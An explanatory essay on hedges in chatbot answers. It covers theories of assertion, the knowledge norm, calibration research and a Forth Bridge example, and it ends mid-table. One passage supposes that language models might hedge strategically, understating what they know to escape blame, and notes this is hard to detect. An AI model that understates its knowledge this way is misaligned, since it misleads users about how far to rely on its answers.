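# Hedges and degrees of commitment in AI answers

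## What hedges are and what they qualify

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. "I think", "probably" and "might" are common English examples, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, use them too. If someone asks a chatbot when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened, it could reply with a flat assertion, meaning a claim without a hedge: "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890." It could also reply "I think the Forth Bridge opened in 1890", "The Forth Bridge probably opened in 1890" or "The Forth Bridge might have opened in 1890". Without their hedges, these three replies make the same claim as the flat assertion. Linguists call this underlying claim the prejacent. All four replies give the same date, but they differ in how much their wording encourages a reader to rely on it.

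### Content, force and commitment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have distinguished an assertion's content from its force. The content is the proposition, such as that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, and the force is what the speaker does with it. Someone who asks "Did the Forth Bridge open in 1890?" uses the same content without claiming that it is true. So does someone who says "If the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, Victoria was still queen". C. S. Peirce likewise observed that people can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about a proposition without changing which proposition it is.

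Hedges are usually described as acting on the force of an utterance. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) compare "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think". Both speakers put forward the proposition that Jane left, but the second takes less responsibility for it. Benton and van Elswyk say that the hedge weakens the speaker's commitment. They chose the word "commitment" because it is fairly neutral between rival theories of assertion, and they decline to endorse the theories on which asserting consists entirely of committing oneself. Why a hedge weakens commitment is disputed, and one answer is that the speaker signals something short of knowledge.

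In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili describes commitment to a claim as having two parts. Speakers who assert a claim become open to criticism if it turns out false, and they take on a duty to answer legitimate challenges by defending the claim or taking it back. Marsili compares someone who says "Luca kissed Mara when they went back home last night" with someone who says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara". A listener can ask either of them "What makes you think that?" But "Is that true?" is an odd question for the guesser, who can reply that they don't know and merely think it likely. The person who made the flat claim can't dismiss the question so easily.

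### Attitudinal and evidential hedges

Benton and van Elswyk sort hedges into two groups. With an attitudinal hedge, the speaker discloses a weak attitude towards the claim. The standard form is "I" plus a verb such as "think", "believe", "hope" or "suspect", either at the start of the sentence or later in it ("Jane, I believe, left the party"). They also put conditionals such as "if I'm not mistaken" in this group. With an evidential hedge, the speaker indicates that the evidence is of a kind people usually consider unreliable. This group includes "apparently", "reportedly" and "evidently", and words of possibility such as "perhaps", "maybe", "might" and "there's a chance".

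The evidential label fits some of these better than others. "Reportedly" points to a source, but "perhaps" doesn't, and it is at most a loose comment on the quality of the evidence. Hedges can also be sorted by grammar, as van Elswyk does in *Hedging in discourse*, into verbs ("I heard"), adverbs ("probably"), auxiliaries ("may") and adjectives ("it is likely that"). "Must" is a disputed case. Some people hear "It must have opened in 1890" as weaker than "It opened in 1890", while van Elswyk thinks it is just as strong.

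A speaker can hedge a claim without describing their own state of mind, for example by attributing it to someone else. If someone asks which plant wilted, the reply "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" offers the monstera as the answer with less confidence than a flat reply would, even though, as van Elswyk notes, the sentence entails nothing about what the speaker thinks. The speaker can cancel this effect by adding "and she's right". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) includes a chatbot answer that names the director of a film "according to IMDb" and then adds that the model cannot confirm this with absolute certainty. The attribution to IMDb hedges the claim in the same way as "Theresa thinks", and the remark about certainty is a second hedge on the same claim.

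### Words that look like hedges

A speaker who says "The monstera sorta wilted" may be entirely sure. "Sorta" changes the claim from wilting to something near it, but the speaker is still fully committed to that vaguer claim. An older usage in linguistics, going back to George Lakoff in the 1970s, also applies "hedge" to words that blur the content of a claim in this way. Van Elswyk and Benton both set these words aside, and the separation is worth keeping for AI answers.

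AI researchers don't always distinguish between words that express less commitment to a claim and words that make the claim less exact. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a study of training models to reason towards explanations, counts "uncertainty markers" in models' written reasoning. The list includes "I think" and "might", as well as "roughly", "somewhat" and "typically". Yet someone who knows the length of the Forth Bridge to the metre can still say that it is roughly two and a half kilometres long. A count based on this list will rise when a text becomes less exact, whether or not it also expresses less commitment.

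Other qualifiers do not weaken the claim. As Benton and van Elswyk point out, "frankly" in "Frankly, Jane left the party" marks the statement as blunt, and the speaker is just as committed to it. Words like "certainly" and "definitely" strengthen a claim. The wider term "confidence marker" covers any expression of how sure or unsure the speaker is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate word lists for hedges ("perhaps", "might", "seem") and boosters ("clearly", "definitely").

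Even a real hedge is weak evidence of how sure the speaker is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025), a survey of how people and models express uncertainty, contrasts "I am sure that you misunderstood this paragraph" with "You might have misunderstood this paragraph". A student who is quite sure may still choose the second wording with a professor, to be polite.

### The same word in two conversations

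Whether a word hedges also depends on the question its sentence answers. Benton and van Elswyk show this with two short dialogues that both use the sentence "Jane probably left the party".

"Probably" can soften a speaker's commitment to a claim or be part of the claim's content, depending on the question being answered. When someone asks "Who left the party?" and hears that Jane probably left, a third person might object, "That's false. Only Jack left the party." The objection is about who left, not about probabilities, so "probably" serves to soften the speaker's commitment to Jane's having left. If the question is instead "Who probably left the party?", the same reply is a claim about what is probable, and the speaker is fully committed to it. The fitting objection is then that Jane's leaving is highly improbable.

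Van Elswyk turns this into a test. A word is hedging if the claim that remains without it answers the question by itself. "The monstera wilted" fully answers "Which plant wilted?", so "might" is a hedge in the reply "The monstera might have wilted". But someone who asks "Might the monstera have wilted?" is not asking for that claim, so "Yes, it might have" is a direct, unhedged reply. The speaker can hedge that reply by saying "I think it might have", where "I think" weakens the speaker's commitment to a possibility and "might" is part of the claim. If the speaker instead answers "Which plant wilted?" with "I think the monstera might have wilted", both "I think" and "might" hedge the claim that the monstera wilted.

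Van Elswyk quotes Robert Stalnaker, who wrote as early as 1970 that "It may be that P" can express a proposition about possibility or indicate the force with which the speaker puts P forward. "I think" at the end of a sentence is a partial exception to this ambiguity, because it nearly always hedges. If someone asks "Do you think the monstera wilted?", the reply "The monstera wilted, I think" sounds slightly odd, because "I think" is hard to hear as part of the answer in that position.

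The hedges in a chatbot's answer can't be counted without looking at the prompt. If a user asks "What is this rash?", the reply "It could be an allergy" is a hedged diagnosis. If the user asks "Could this rash be an allergy?", the same reply answers the question in full. Word lists can't detect this difference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* sensibly discards a match when a negation appears within the three words before it, so that "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. But no rule of that kind could separate the two uses of "could", since the replies are identical and only the question differs.

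### Disclaimers, refusals, surveys and percentages

Several other things in AI answers look cautious and are easy to lump in with hedges.

A hedge qualifies a specific claim, whereas a disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", is a general warning about the source that applies equally to every sentence in the answer, true or false. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give the example of a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician without qualification, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". The hedge shows the reader that the birth year is the claim to check, which a disclaimer would not do.

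When a chatbot refuses, it gives no answer, so there is no claim to weaken. Yona and colleagues exclude refusals from their scoring because there is no answer whose confidence or correctness they could measure. A refusal can itself be hedged ("I'm not sure I can help with that"), so *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways models decline requests, records hedging as a separate feature. "I don't know when it opened" is slightly different. It withholds the date, but taken literally it is an unhedged claim about the speaker.

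A survey of both sides ("some historians say this, others say that") may contain no hedge, because each report in it can be stated without qualification. The reply "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" still offers one plant as the answer, but if the speaker adds that Tom thinks it was the fern, the speaker no longer offers an answer. The reply "It opened in either 1889 or 1890" is similar, in that the speaker fully asserts a less informative claim. Yona and colleagues class it as implicit uncertainty and set it aside. "It opened in the late nineteenth century" also gives a broader claim that the speaker can make without a hedge.

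Only some conditionals are hedges. "If I'm not mistaken" hedges whatever claim it accompanies, whereas "If you mean the global premiere" resolves an ambiguity in the question and can be followed by an unhedged answer.

Percentages come closest to hedges. Ulmer and colleagues compare "It is possible that Mo will pass the exam" with "There is a 40% chance Mo will pass the exam", which both convey uncertainty. A number can be compared directly with how often such claims come true, but someone has to decide what "possible" means before making that comparison. The precision of percentages is partly an illusion, because people round to multiples of five and ten. Listeners know this, so they usually take "65%" as an approximation, while "52%" suggests that someone has done a calculation. Whether a percentage is a hedge depends on the question, as it does with words. If someone asks "How likely is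 rain?", "65%" is the answer itself rather than a hedge on it.

### Expressed confidence, intrinsic confidence and accuracy

Research on model hedging compares expressed confidence, intrinsic confidence and accuracy. Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, in words or in a stated number. For words, Yona and colleagues define it as the probability that a reader would assign to the claim being true, based only on the answer. Flat assertions also express confidence, usually a lot, so Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, treat the absence of a hedge as a marker too. Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of how sure the model is, which researchers usually base on how consistently the model repeats a claim when they sample its answer again. Accuracy is how often the claims are true.

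Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, distinguish two kinds of calibration. An answer is faithfully calibrated when its expressed confidence matches the model's intrinsic confidence. Factual calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so about 70 percent of the claims that a model presents as 70 percent likely should be true. Eikema and colleagues illustrate why the two need separate treatment with the question "Who pushed Big Bird?" Their imagined model spreads its answers over Elmo, Grover and Oscar. The answer "Elmo did it" could be correct and still fail to convey that spread, and a developer could fix the wording without changing which character the model names.

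An answer can be faithfully calibrated but factually miscalibrated, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that is very confident in falsehoods it learned from its training data. To apply this to bridges, suppose the training text was full of wrong opening dates, so the model gives 1883 for the Forth Bridge every time anyone asks. The reply "The Forth Bridge opened in 1883" is then faithfully calibrated, because the unhedged wording matches the model's consistent answers. It is factually miscalibrated because it sounds certain, although the model's claims about bridge dates are mostly false. If the model instead replied "I think it opened in 1883, but I'm really not sure", its factual calibration would be good, because the hedge suits its poor record on bridge dates. But the reply would misrepresent the model's confidence, since the model shows no sign of being unsure.

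Yona and colleagues use the case to argue that faithfulness is the better target. Factual calibration requires a model to tell its true claims from its false ones, and a model that couldn't do so would have to hedge all of them equally, which would make the hedges useless. This is a fair point about what one can ask of a model, but a faithful answer can still tell a reader, without a hedge, that the bridge opened in 1883 when it didn't. Faithful hedges help that reader only as far as the model tends to be uncertain where it is wrong.

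## The view that a hedge signals a weaker epistemic position

Van Elswyk's positional theory explains hedging by the epistemic position that speakers signal, such as knowing a claim, believing it, guessing it or finding it possible. Anyone who makes a flat assertion signals by default that they know the claim, and a hedge overrides that signal. Someone who says "I think the Forth Bridge opened in 1890" signals only that they think so, which is a weaker position than knowing it.

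The theory only works if unhedged assertions signal knowledge, since otherwise a hedge would have nothing to override. Most of the evidence comes from sentences and exchanges that sound fine with a hedge and wrong without one, or the reverse.

### What a flat assertion signals

"The Forth Bridge opened in 1890, but I don't know that it did" sounds odd. It isn't a contradiction, because the bridge did open in 1890 and plenty of people don't know that. G. E. Moore puzzled over such sentences in the 1940s, and philosophers call them Moorean. Adding a hedge removes the oddity, so "The Forth Bridge, I believe, opened in 1890, but I don't know that it did" is ordinary English.

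In *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, Benton explains the oddity with the knowledge norm of assertion, a rule made prominent by Timothy Williamson, under which one must assert a claim only if one knows it. Write Kp for "the speaker knows that p". To assert "p, but I don't know that p" properly, the speaker would have to know both halves, so both Kp and K(not Kp) would have to hold. But only truths can be known, so K(not Kp) implies not Kp, which contradicts Kp. The sentence can therefore be true, but nobody can properly assert it. If the speaker says "I believe that p" instead, the first half no longer requires Kp, and the contradiction disappears. Weaker norms have more trouble explaining the oddity. If assertion required only justified belief, the Moorean sentence should be acceptable, because a person can have good reason to believe both that the bridge opened in 1890 and that they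 don't know it did.

Listeners treat flat assertions as claims to knowledge too. "How do you know?" is a natural reply to "The bridge opened in 1890", although the speaker never mentioned knowing anything. Benton points out that "Do you really know that?" is a more aggressive reply and "You don't know that!" more aggressive still, as one would expect if knowledge gives a speaker the authority to assert. But "How do you know?" is out of place after "The bridge probably opened in 1890". Van Elswyk suggests in *Hedged testimony* that the listener should instead ask why it is probable.

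The same standard appears in how people ask questions and decline to answer them. People use "When did the bridge open?" and "Do you know when the bridge opened?" to ask for the same information. Someone who can't help can excuse themselves by saying "I don't know", even if they have a hunch. That would be a poor excuse if believing something were enough to entitle them to answer.

A verb can hedge only if it describes a position that leaves room for error. "I think" and "I believe" sound natural at the end of a sentence, but "The bridge opened in 1890, I know" sounds redundant. Benton and van Elswyk infer that the speaker has already conveyed knowledge by making the statement, so "I know" adds nothing. Hedging and then claiming to know also sounds strange: "The bridge opened in 1890, perhaps; indeed, I know it did." "I learned" doesn't hedge either, because nobody can learn something false.

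Van Elswyk distinguishes signalling that one knows something from being required by a norm to know what one asserts. The signal might come from the norm, from a convention about declarative sentences, or from an unspoken "I know" in the grammar. Someone could therefore reject Williamson's norm and still accept the positional account of hedges.

Experiments have mostly tested the norm of assertion. According to *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, the hypothesis that this norm is knowledge is "beyond reasonable doubt". Markus Kneer had challenged the hypothesis in 2018 with studies in which participants tended to judge that people should assert things that were false. Follow-up studies found a confound, and once the researchers removed it, participants again treated truth as essential to proper assertion. That result rules out norms that permit asserting a well-supported falsehood, but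 it fits a truth norm and a knowledge norm equally well, so the linguistic evidence has to distinguish between them.

### Whether flat assertion is already weak

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that flat assertion doesn't require knowledge, or even much confidence. If they are right, a flat assertion need not signal a strong epistemic position, so a hedge has less room to signal a weaker one.

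They begin with everyday statements. John is bringing takeaway for dinner, and Liam puts the chance of Indian food at 55 percent, Chinese at 25, Thai at 15 and Italian at 5. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian. That's his favorite, after all." Nobody would find this odd. In another case, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. When asked who she thinks will win, Jill replies, "It'll be Claire", although the chance is only one in four. A host who has 98 acceptances for a gala can say that 98 guests will come, but if each guest has an independent 1 percent chance of dropping out, the probability that all of them turn up is about 37 percent (0.99 to the power of 98).

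Mandelkern and Dorst have a case that answers the objection that Liam does know, in some relaxed sense of "know". A game-show contestant admits to having no idea when the Seven Years' War began, beyond its being in the 1700s. The host insists on a guess, and the contestant says, "Ok, hm. The war started in 1760." They think this sounds perfectly fine, even though the contestant has just disclaimed knowledge.

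They also look at how people ask for assertions and report them. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal way to get someone to say "Joe will win", whereas "What are you certain of about the race?" invites trivial answers. If Liam says flatly that John will bring Indian food, Mark can report that Liam thinks so, but it would be odd for him to report, on that basis alone, that Liam is certain. A listener can also naturally ask Liam "Are you sure?", while "Do you think that?" would be baffling. A belief norm would explain the contrast, since Liam's assertion already indicates that he believes what he said but leaves open whether he is certain.

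The knowledge view has the most trouble with Mandelkern and Dorst's argument about certainty. It is as bad to say "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't" as it is to say "John will bring Indian, but I don't know that he will". A knowledge norm doesn't forbid the first sentence, since most philosophers accept that people can know things without ruling out every remote alternative. A certainty norm would forbid it, but then almost nobody could assert where they had parked. Williamson responds that people resist letting the standards for knowledge and certainty differ within a conversation. Mandelkern and Dorst doubt that this explains all such cases, because "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" is bad too, and no ordinary standard of knowledge requires a willingness to bet one's life.

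Their own tentative suggestion is a norm of "epistemic posturing," which requires a speaker to act absolutely certain of something while asserting it. The norm applies only during the assertion, so the contestant can admit ignorance in the sentences before and after it. They admit they can't explain why such a norm would exist.

In a joint reply to these arguments, Van Elswyk and Benton say that everyone they asked preferred "My guess is that the war started in 1760" to the contestant's bare "The war started in 1760", and they don't accept that the bare version is the best answer. They compare a request for a guess to a teacher coaxing half-formed ideas out of a class. The teacher has lowered the standard, so can't fairly challenge a student for not knowing. Other flat guesses, they suggest, might be excusable breaches of the norm. They concede that this defence makes the norm harder to refute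 with examples, which is partly why they want experiments.

As for the questions and reports, someone who asks "What do you think?" may get a stronger answer than they asked for. Reporting that Liam thinks John will bring Indian doesn't deny that Liam knows it, whereas reporting that he "merely thinks" so does. Van Elswyk and Benton also argue that posturing can't be the full explanation. A speaker's pretence of certainty doesn't assure the listener that anything supports the claim, so some further norm must govern the quality of what people say, and they expect that norm to require knowledge. They could add that if a 55 percent chance entitled Liam to a flat answer, it would be hard to explain why people in his situation so often say "I don't know, but my guess is Indian".

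The sentences about certainty remain awkward for defenders of the knowledge view, and the excuse "I don't know" remains awkward for their critics. The dispute also depends partly on the kind of conversation. Mandelkern and Dorst rely heavily on predictions and guesses, and they accept that in many settings people expect others to say only what they know. A question about when a bridge opened looks like one of those settings, although their examples also include a claim about the past, in which a parent flatly tells a child that a meteor 20 miles wide struck the Earth and caused the dinosaurs' extinction.

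Hedges still make a difference on the weak view. Someone who says "I think the bank is open" could have said "I know", and choosing the weaker verb suggests that they don't know. Someone who says only "The bank is open" may or may not know. A listener would therefore learn from the hedge that the speaker lacks knowledge, but couldn't infer from a missing hedge that the speaker has it. The risk for someone reading a chatbot's answer is that they take an unhedged claim as known.

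### Why speakers hedge

Van Elswyk argues that hedging exists to alert hearers to risk, in the same sense that hearts exist to pump blood. Earlier hearts pumped blood, this benefited the animals that had them, and that benefit explains why there are still hearts. Individual speakers can hedge for any reason, including to mock a friend who hedges too much, but Van Elswyk wants to explain why the practice persists.

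Relying on what somebody says is risky because the speaker may be lying, or may be sincere but poorly placed to make the claim. Van Elswyk calls the second risk positional risk. For example, a hearer who believes a speaker's claim that a bridge opened in 1890 will be right if the speaker knows it, but may well be wrong if the speaker is only guessing.

If a flat assertion signals knowledge, a hedge lets speakers share what they suspect without claiming to know it. A speaker who suspects that a bridge opened in 1890 but can't hedge must either say "It opened in 1890" or say nothing. The assertion deceives the hearer about how much the speaker knows. The hearer will trust the date too much, and the speaker will be blamed if the truth comes out. Silence deprives the hearer of a useful lead and the speaker of any influence on what the hearer thinks. "It opened in 1890, I think" gives the hearer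 the date and indicates how strongly the speaker can support it.

Van Elswyk considers two rival accounts, that hedging exists to protect the speaker's reputation or that it exists to reduce the speaker's responsibility. He agrees that hedging has these effects. But a form of communication survives only if it benefits both sides, and a hearer gains nothing from a speaker who is merely harder to hold to account. If self-protection were the whole point, every hedge would give the hearer a reason to suspect the speaker was hiding something. The rival accounts also don't explain why hedges are words about evidence and attitudes. English has phrases that openly protect a reputation, such as "You didn't hear this from me, but", or openly refuse responsibility, such as "Don't hold me to this, but", and neither kind indicates whether the speaker knows.

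Research on witnesses and advisers gives the account some support. In a 2007 study that van Elswyk cites, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that participants were more likely to believe speakers who had made an error if those speakers had expressed hesitation about it. So hedging needn't make a speaker less credible, provided that the speaker hedges the claims that turn out to be wrong.

Besides silence and deception, a speaker without hedges could make a broader claim, such as "It opened in the late nineteenth century", and might well know it to be true. The hearer would then miss the speaker's best estimate of the year, so hedges would still be useful. The charge of deception also assumes that a flat assertion signals knowledge. If Mandelkern and Dorst are right, the speaker could sometimes state the best estimate flatly without misleading anyone. Hedges would then serve to make the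 risk of error plain when the hearer can't tell a guess from knowledge.

### The positional norm

Hedges can alert hearers to risk only if speakers mostly use them honestly. The knowledge norm can't ensure this, because it covers only assertions, and someone who says "I guess it opened in 1890" does nothing wrong by merely guessing. Benton and van Elswyk see two ways to deal with such utterances. One is to classify hedged claims as acts other than assertion, such as conjectures. The other is to loosen the norm to cover hedged claims too, but then it no longer explains what a speaker hedges against.

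Van Elswyk avoids the choice by proposing a norm for declarative sentences in general. His positional norm is that one must use a declarative sentence only if one occupies the epistemic position that it signals in that context. The requirement varies with the wording:

| What the speaker says | Position it signals | What the norm requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | p is known | The speaker knows p |
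| p, I think | p is thought | The speaker thinks p |
| I guess that p | p is guessed | The speaker guesses p |
| Probably p | p is probable | p is probable for the speaker |
| It is possible that p | p is possible | p is possible for the speaker |

The first row is the knowledge norm. The other rows apply only when the extra words are hedges. When "probably" is part of the answer itself, the first row applies, and the speaker must know that 1890 is probable.

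The positional norm forbids two kinds of misrepresentation. The first, which Van Elswyk calls anti-representation, includes lying. A speaker who believes that the bridge did not open in 1890 may not say that it did, or even that it probably did. The second is over-representation, as when a speaker who has only guessed the year states it flatly. Van Elswyk regards the norm as a social one, which people come to value for its own sake and enforce by criticising those who break it. Whether people really follow it is an empirical question, and although he cites a good deal of experimental support for the knowledge norm, he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has investigated the norms around hedging as carefully. The lower rows of the table therefore rest on linguistic judgements and on the simplicity of having one norm for every case.

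### What the hearer may conclude and pass on

If speakers generally follow the positional norm, hearers can presume that a speaker occupies the position the speaker signals. Van Elswyk infers that the speaker's words give the hearer warrant only for an attitude no stronger than that position. He uses "warrant" to mean support that holds unless there is some reason for doubt.

A speaker who follows the norm signals only a position that they are in, and the support they pass on is whatever supports that position. If the speaker's evidence makes it merely possible that the bridge opened in 1890, neither the speaker nor a hearer with nothing else to go on would be justified in believing that it did. Hearers can also conclude less than the speaker signals, since someone who finds the speaker a bit shifty can reasonably discount a flat assertion.

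The limit concerns the speaker's words alone. A hearer who has learned from experience that a colleague says "probably" about things he or she knows can reasonably take the word as a sign of knowledge, because the hearer is combining it with other evidence.

A second limit applies when the hearer repeats the claim. Suppose Ana tells Ben flatly that the bridge opened in 1890, Ben tells Carla, and Carla asks Ben how he knows. Ben can refer her to Ana. Philosophers call this a right of deferral, and it depends on the presumption that Ana has what she needs to meet the challenge. If Ana had said only that the bridge might have opened in 1890, Ben could refer Carla to her for that possibility. But if he had repeated it as a flat statement, he would have to justify the added certainty himself, because the right of deferral extends only as far as the epistemic position Ana signalled.

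This view also explains how hedging reduces responsibility. Benton and van Elswyk had earlier proposed that speakers bear more responsibility when they represent themselves as being in a stronger epistemic position, but they didn't explain why. Van Elswyk's later explanation is that speakers are responsible for being in the position they signal, and a weaker position is easier to be in. Someone who says of a bridge, "It probably opened in 1890," deserves blame if 1890 wasn't probable on their evidence. If it was, they have fully met their responsibility even if the bridge opened in another year. On theories that explain assertion in terms of the speaker's commitments, responsibility is instead basic, and hedging affects it directly.

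### Four answers about a bridge

Suppose a user writing a leaflet on Scottish bridges asks a chatbot when the Forth Bridge opened. Suppose also that the chatbot can know, think or guess things.

A chatbot that says "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" without a hedge signals that it knows the date. The user may believe the date, presume that they now know it, and print it without qualification. If an editor asks how they know, they can point to the chatbot, which should be able to explain how it knows. If the chatbot guessed the year, it broke the positional norm, even though the year is correct.

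A chatbot should say "I think the Forth Bridge opened in 1890" only if it thinks so, and the fitting challenge is "Why do you think that?" Van Elswyk holds that a hearer can reasonably believe a claim hedged with "I believe". Whether the same holds for "I think" depends on whether thinking and believing are the same state, which he leaves open. Either way, the user can't pass the date on as known and hold the chatbot responsible for it. If the user prints the date in a leaflet without the hedge, an editor who asks for a source is entitled to a better one than the chatbot's answer.

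To say "The Forth Bridge probably opened in 1890", the chatbot must have evidence that makes 1890 probable, and the user can ask why it is probable. Drawing on Sarah Moss's account of probabilistic content, Van Elswyk suggests that the user is then warranted in being more than 50% confident of the date. The leaflet could say "probably 1890", and the user could refer questions about the word "probably" back to the chatbot.

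It is less clear whether "I think" or "probably" is the stronger hedge. This matters because, on this view, a user should not conclude or pass on anything stronger than the position signalled. "Probably" is stronger than "possibly", since whatever is probable is possible. "I think" has no such fixed place. According to Mandelkern and Dorst, somebody can say "I think Claire will win" when her chance is one in four, which would put "I think" well below "probably". But they also find "Probably Joe" a natural answer when Joe has a 45 percent chance in a five-way race, so "probably" may not always mean more than one half. Until the meanings of these words are settled, users cannot know exactly what position they are supposed to match.

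The norm for saying "The Forth Bridge might have opened in 1890" is much weaker, requiring only that the chatbot's evidence leave 1890 open. The user could ask what points to that year, but shouldn't believe on this basis that the bridge opened then, or print 1890 as the date. Van Elswyk holds that the answer can still draw the user's attention to a possibility they had overlooked and give them a reason to take it seriously, even if they already regarded 1890 as possible. The chatbot would have broken the norm if a record in its evidence ruled out 1890, but not merely because the bridge was later found to have opened in another year.

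### Hedging more than one needs to

Suppose instead that the chatbot knows the date and still says "I think the Forth Bridge opened in 1890". Van Elswyk calls this under-representation, and the positional norm allows it. Knowing something entails thinking it, so the chatbot is in the position it signals. The same goes for "probably" and "might", because anything the chatbot knows is also probable and possible for it. "I guess" is less clear, since it is at least odd to say that someone is guessing what they know.

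A hedged answer can still mislead. Someone who says "I ate some of the pizza" leads a listener to infer that they didn't eat all of it, even though the statement would be true if they had. Linguists call this an implicature. Similarly, a speaker who chooses "I think" over a stronger form leads the listener to infer that the speaker doesn't know. If the speaker does know, the inference is false, and the speaker has encouraged it without breaching the positional norm. Van Elswyk leaves room for other norms against this. Misleading people with hedges is wrong to the extent that misleading them by implicature is wrong in general.

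People have reasons to understate what they know. A speaker in a hostile meeting may add "I think" to avoid blame if they can't defend the claim on the spot. A guest may soften a political fact that annoys their host. Language models might hedge strategically too. Strategic hedging is hard to detect because hedges normally express doubt, so a speaker who is challenged can always claim to have been unsure.

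Hedging a known fact makes extra work for the hearer. If a chatbot knows that a bridge opened in 1890 but says that it might have, a user writing a leaflet about the bridge is justified only in treating 1890 as a possibility. They then have to look the date up. If the chatbot had stated the date flatly, the user could have believed it and put it in the leaflet.

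## The view that a hedge weakens the commitment or changes the claim

On van Elswyk's theory, people who hedge bear less responsibility because they signal a weaker epistemic position. Two rival views explain this reduced responsibility without starting from the speaker's epistemic position. On the commitment view, a speaker who asserts something takes on a duty to defend it, and a hedge lightens that duty. On the content view, someone who says "The Forth Bridge probably opened in 1890" takes on the full duty to defend a different claim, that 1890 is the probable year.

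The two views differ when a speaker says a bridge probably opened in 1890 and it actually opened in 1889. On the commitment view, the speaker put forward a false date, but with weak commitment. On the content view, the speaker may have made no mistake, because 1890 could have been the probable year given the evidence at the time.

### Asserting as taking on a duty

Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, traces the commitment view to C. S. Peirce, whose model was the affidavit. People who sign an affidavit can be penalized if what they swear is untrue. Peirce thought every assertion works like this, except that an ordinary speaker risks losing a reputation for truthfulness. On this model, a hedge would reduce how much the speaker stands to lose.

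Shapiro doubts that having something at stake is enough to make a statement an assertion. A detective who declares "I'll eat my hat if Smith isn't guilty" has something to lose. If someone produces apparent proof of Smith's innocence, the detective must explain it away or eat the hat. But if someone merely asks for the evidence against Smith, the detective can reply "Just wait and you'll see". A person who flatly asserts that Smith is guilty can't put the question off so easily. Conjectures and even some guesses also put a speaker's reputation at risk, so having a stake doesn't distinguish assertions from them.

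The philosophers Robert Brandom, John MacFarlane and Michael Rescorla give the central place to the duty to answer challenges. Shapiro's general version of their approach, which follows Brandom most closely, has two clauses. Until a speaker withdraws an assertion that p,

1. the speaker must respond to appropriate challenges by citing some warrant for the truth of p, neutralising the challenge or withdrawing the assertion; and
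2. a hearer who repeats p can normally answer challenges by replying that the speaker asserted it, which hands the job of justifying p back to the speaker.

The second clause is the right of deferral that van Elswyk derives from a norm. For Brandom, it is part of what asserting is.

A hedge could reduce both a speaker's duty to justify a claim and the duty to answer questions about it when others repeat it. Someone who says that the bridge probably opened in 1890 would have to give grounds for favouring 1890 over other years, but not for ruling the others out. A hearer who repeated the date without the hedge could no longer refer every question about it back to the speaker.

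How much a hedge changes also depends on which challenges are appropriate. For Brandom, a challenge is an incompatible assertion with an equal initial claim to be justified. Suppose Ana says flatly that the bridge opened in 1890, and Ben says he thinks it was 1889. By hedging, Ben seems to give up that equal claim, so Ana could let his remark pass, whereas a flat "It was 1889" would require her to respond. Rescorla favours a wider rule, on which any request for a justification is an appropriate challenge, so Ben would only need to ask Ana to justify her date.

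In 1958, Stephen Toulmin connected words like "probably" with the support a speaker can offer. He described asserting as staking one's credit on a claim, and thought that an asserter should be able to answer the question "What have you got to go on?" He added that the quality of a speaker's evidence determines "what sort of qualifier he is entitled to include in his statements." By choosing a qualifier, speakers authorise their hearers to rely on the claim more or less heavily. Van Elswyk quotes the passage on qualifiers in support of his own theory, but it suits the commitment view just as well, because authorising reliance means taking some responsibility for it.

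In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (1985), John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken ranked speech acts by strength. Swearing, asserting and conjecturing that the bridge opened in 1890 all have the same point, which is to represent the world as being a certain way, but swearing is stronger than asserting, and conjecturing is weaker.

It isn't obvious what a lower degree of commitment requires of a speaker. The speaker might be partly committed to defending the date, or fully committed to defending it to a lower standard. Benton and van Elswyk observe that philosophers usually treat commitment and responsibility as all or nothing, which favours the second reading. That reading is also easier to apply, because it is unclear what a partial duty would require the speaker to do.

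### Weak assertion

Incurvati and Schlöder (2019) argue in *Weak Assertion* that "perhaps" changes the speech act but not its content. They call the resulting act weak assertion and give a precise account of the very small commitment it carries.

Comparing "perhaps" with "might" provides evidence that some hedges weaken the speaker's commitment while others change the claim. People say "If it might be raining, I'd better take an umbrella", but not "If perhaps it is raining, I'd better take an umbrella". They naturally agree with "Is it perhaps resin?" by saying "Yes, it is", and with "Might it be resin?" by saying "Yes, it might be". So "might" is part of the content of the second question, while "perhaps" only makes the first more tentative. Adding "perhaps" to a command likewise turns it into a suggestion. "Perhaps" also differs from a comment on the speech act, such as "frankly", which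 leaves the speaker's commitment unchanged.

To explain what a weak assertion does, Incurvati and Schlöder use Robert Stalnaker's picture of conversation. The people in a conversation share a stock of things they take for granted, called the common ground, and an assertion is a proposal to add to it. A proposal succeeds only if everyone accepts it, so people also need ways to block one. This gives four acts, here applied to the question of whether the Forth Bridge opened in 1890:

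| Act | Example | Effect on the common ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong assertion | "Yes, it did." | Proposes adding that it opened in 1890 |
| Strong rejection | "No, it was another year." | Proposes adding that it didn't open in 1890 |
| Weak assertion | "Perhaps." | Blocks adding that it didn't open in 1890 |
| Weak rejection | "No, not as far as I know." | Blocks adding that it opened in 1890 |

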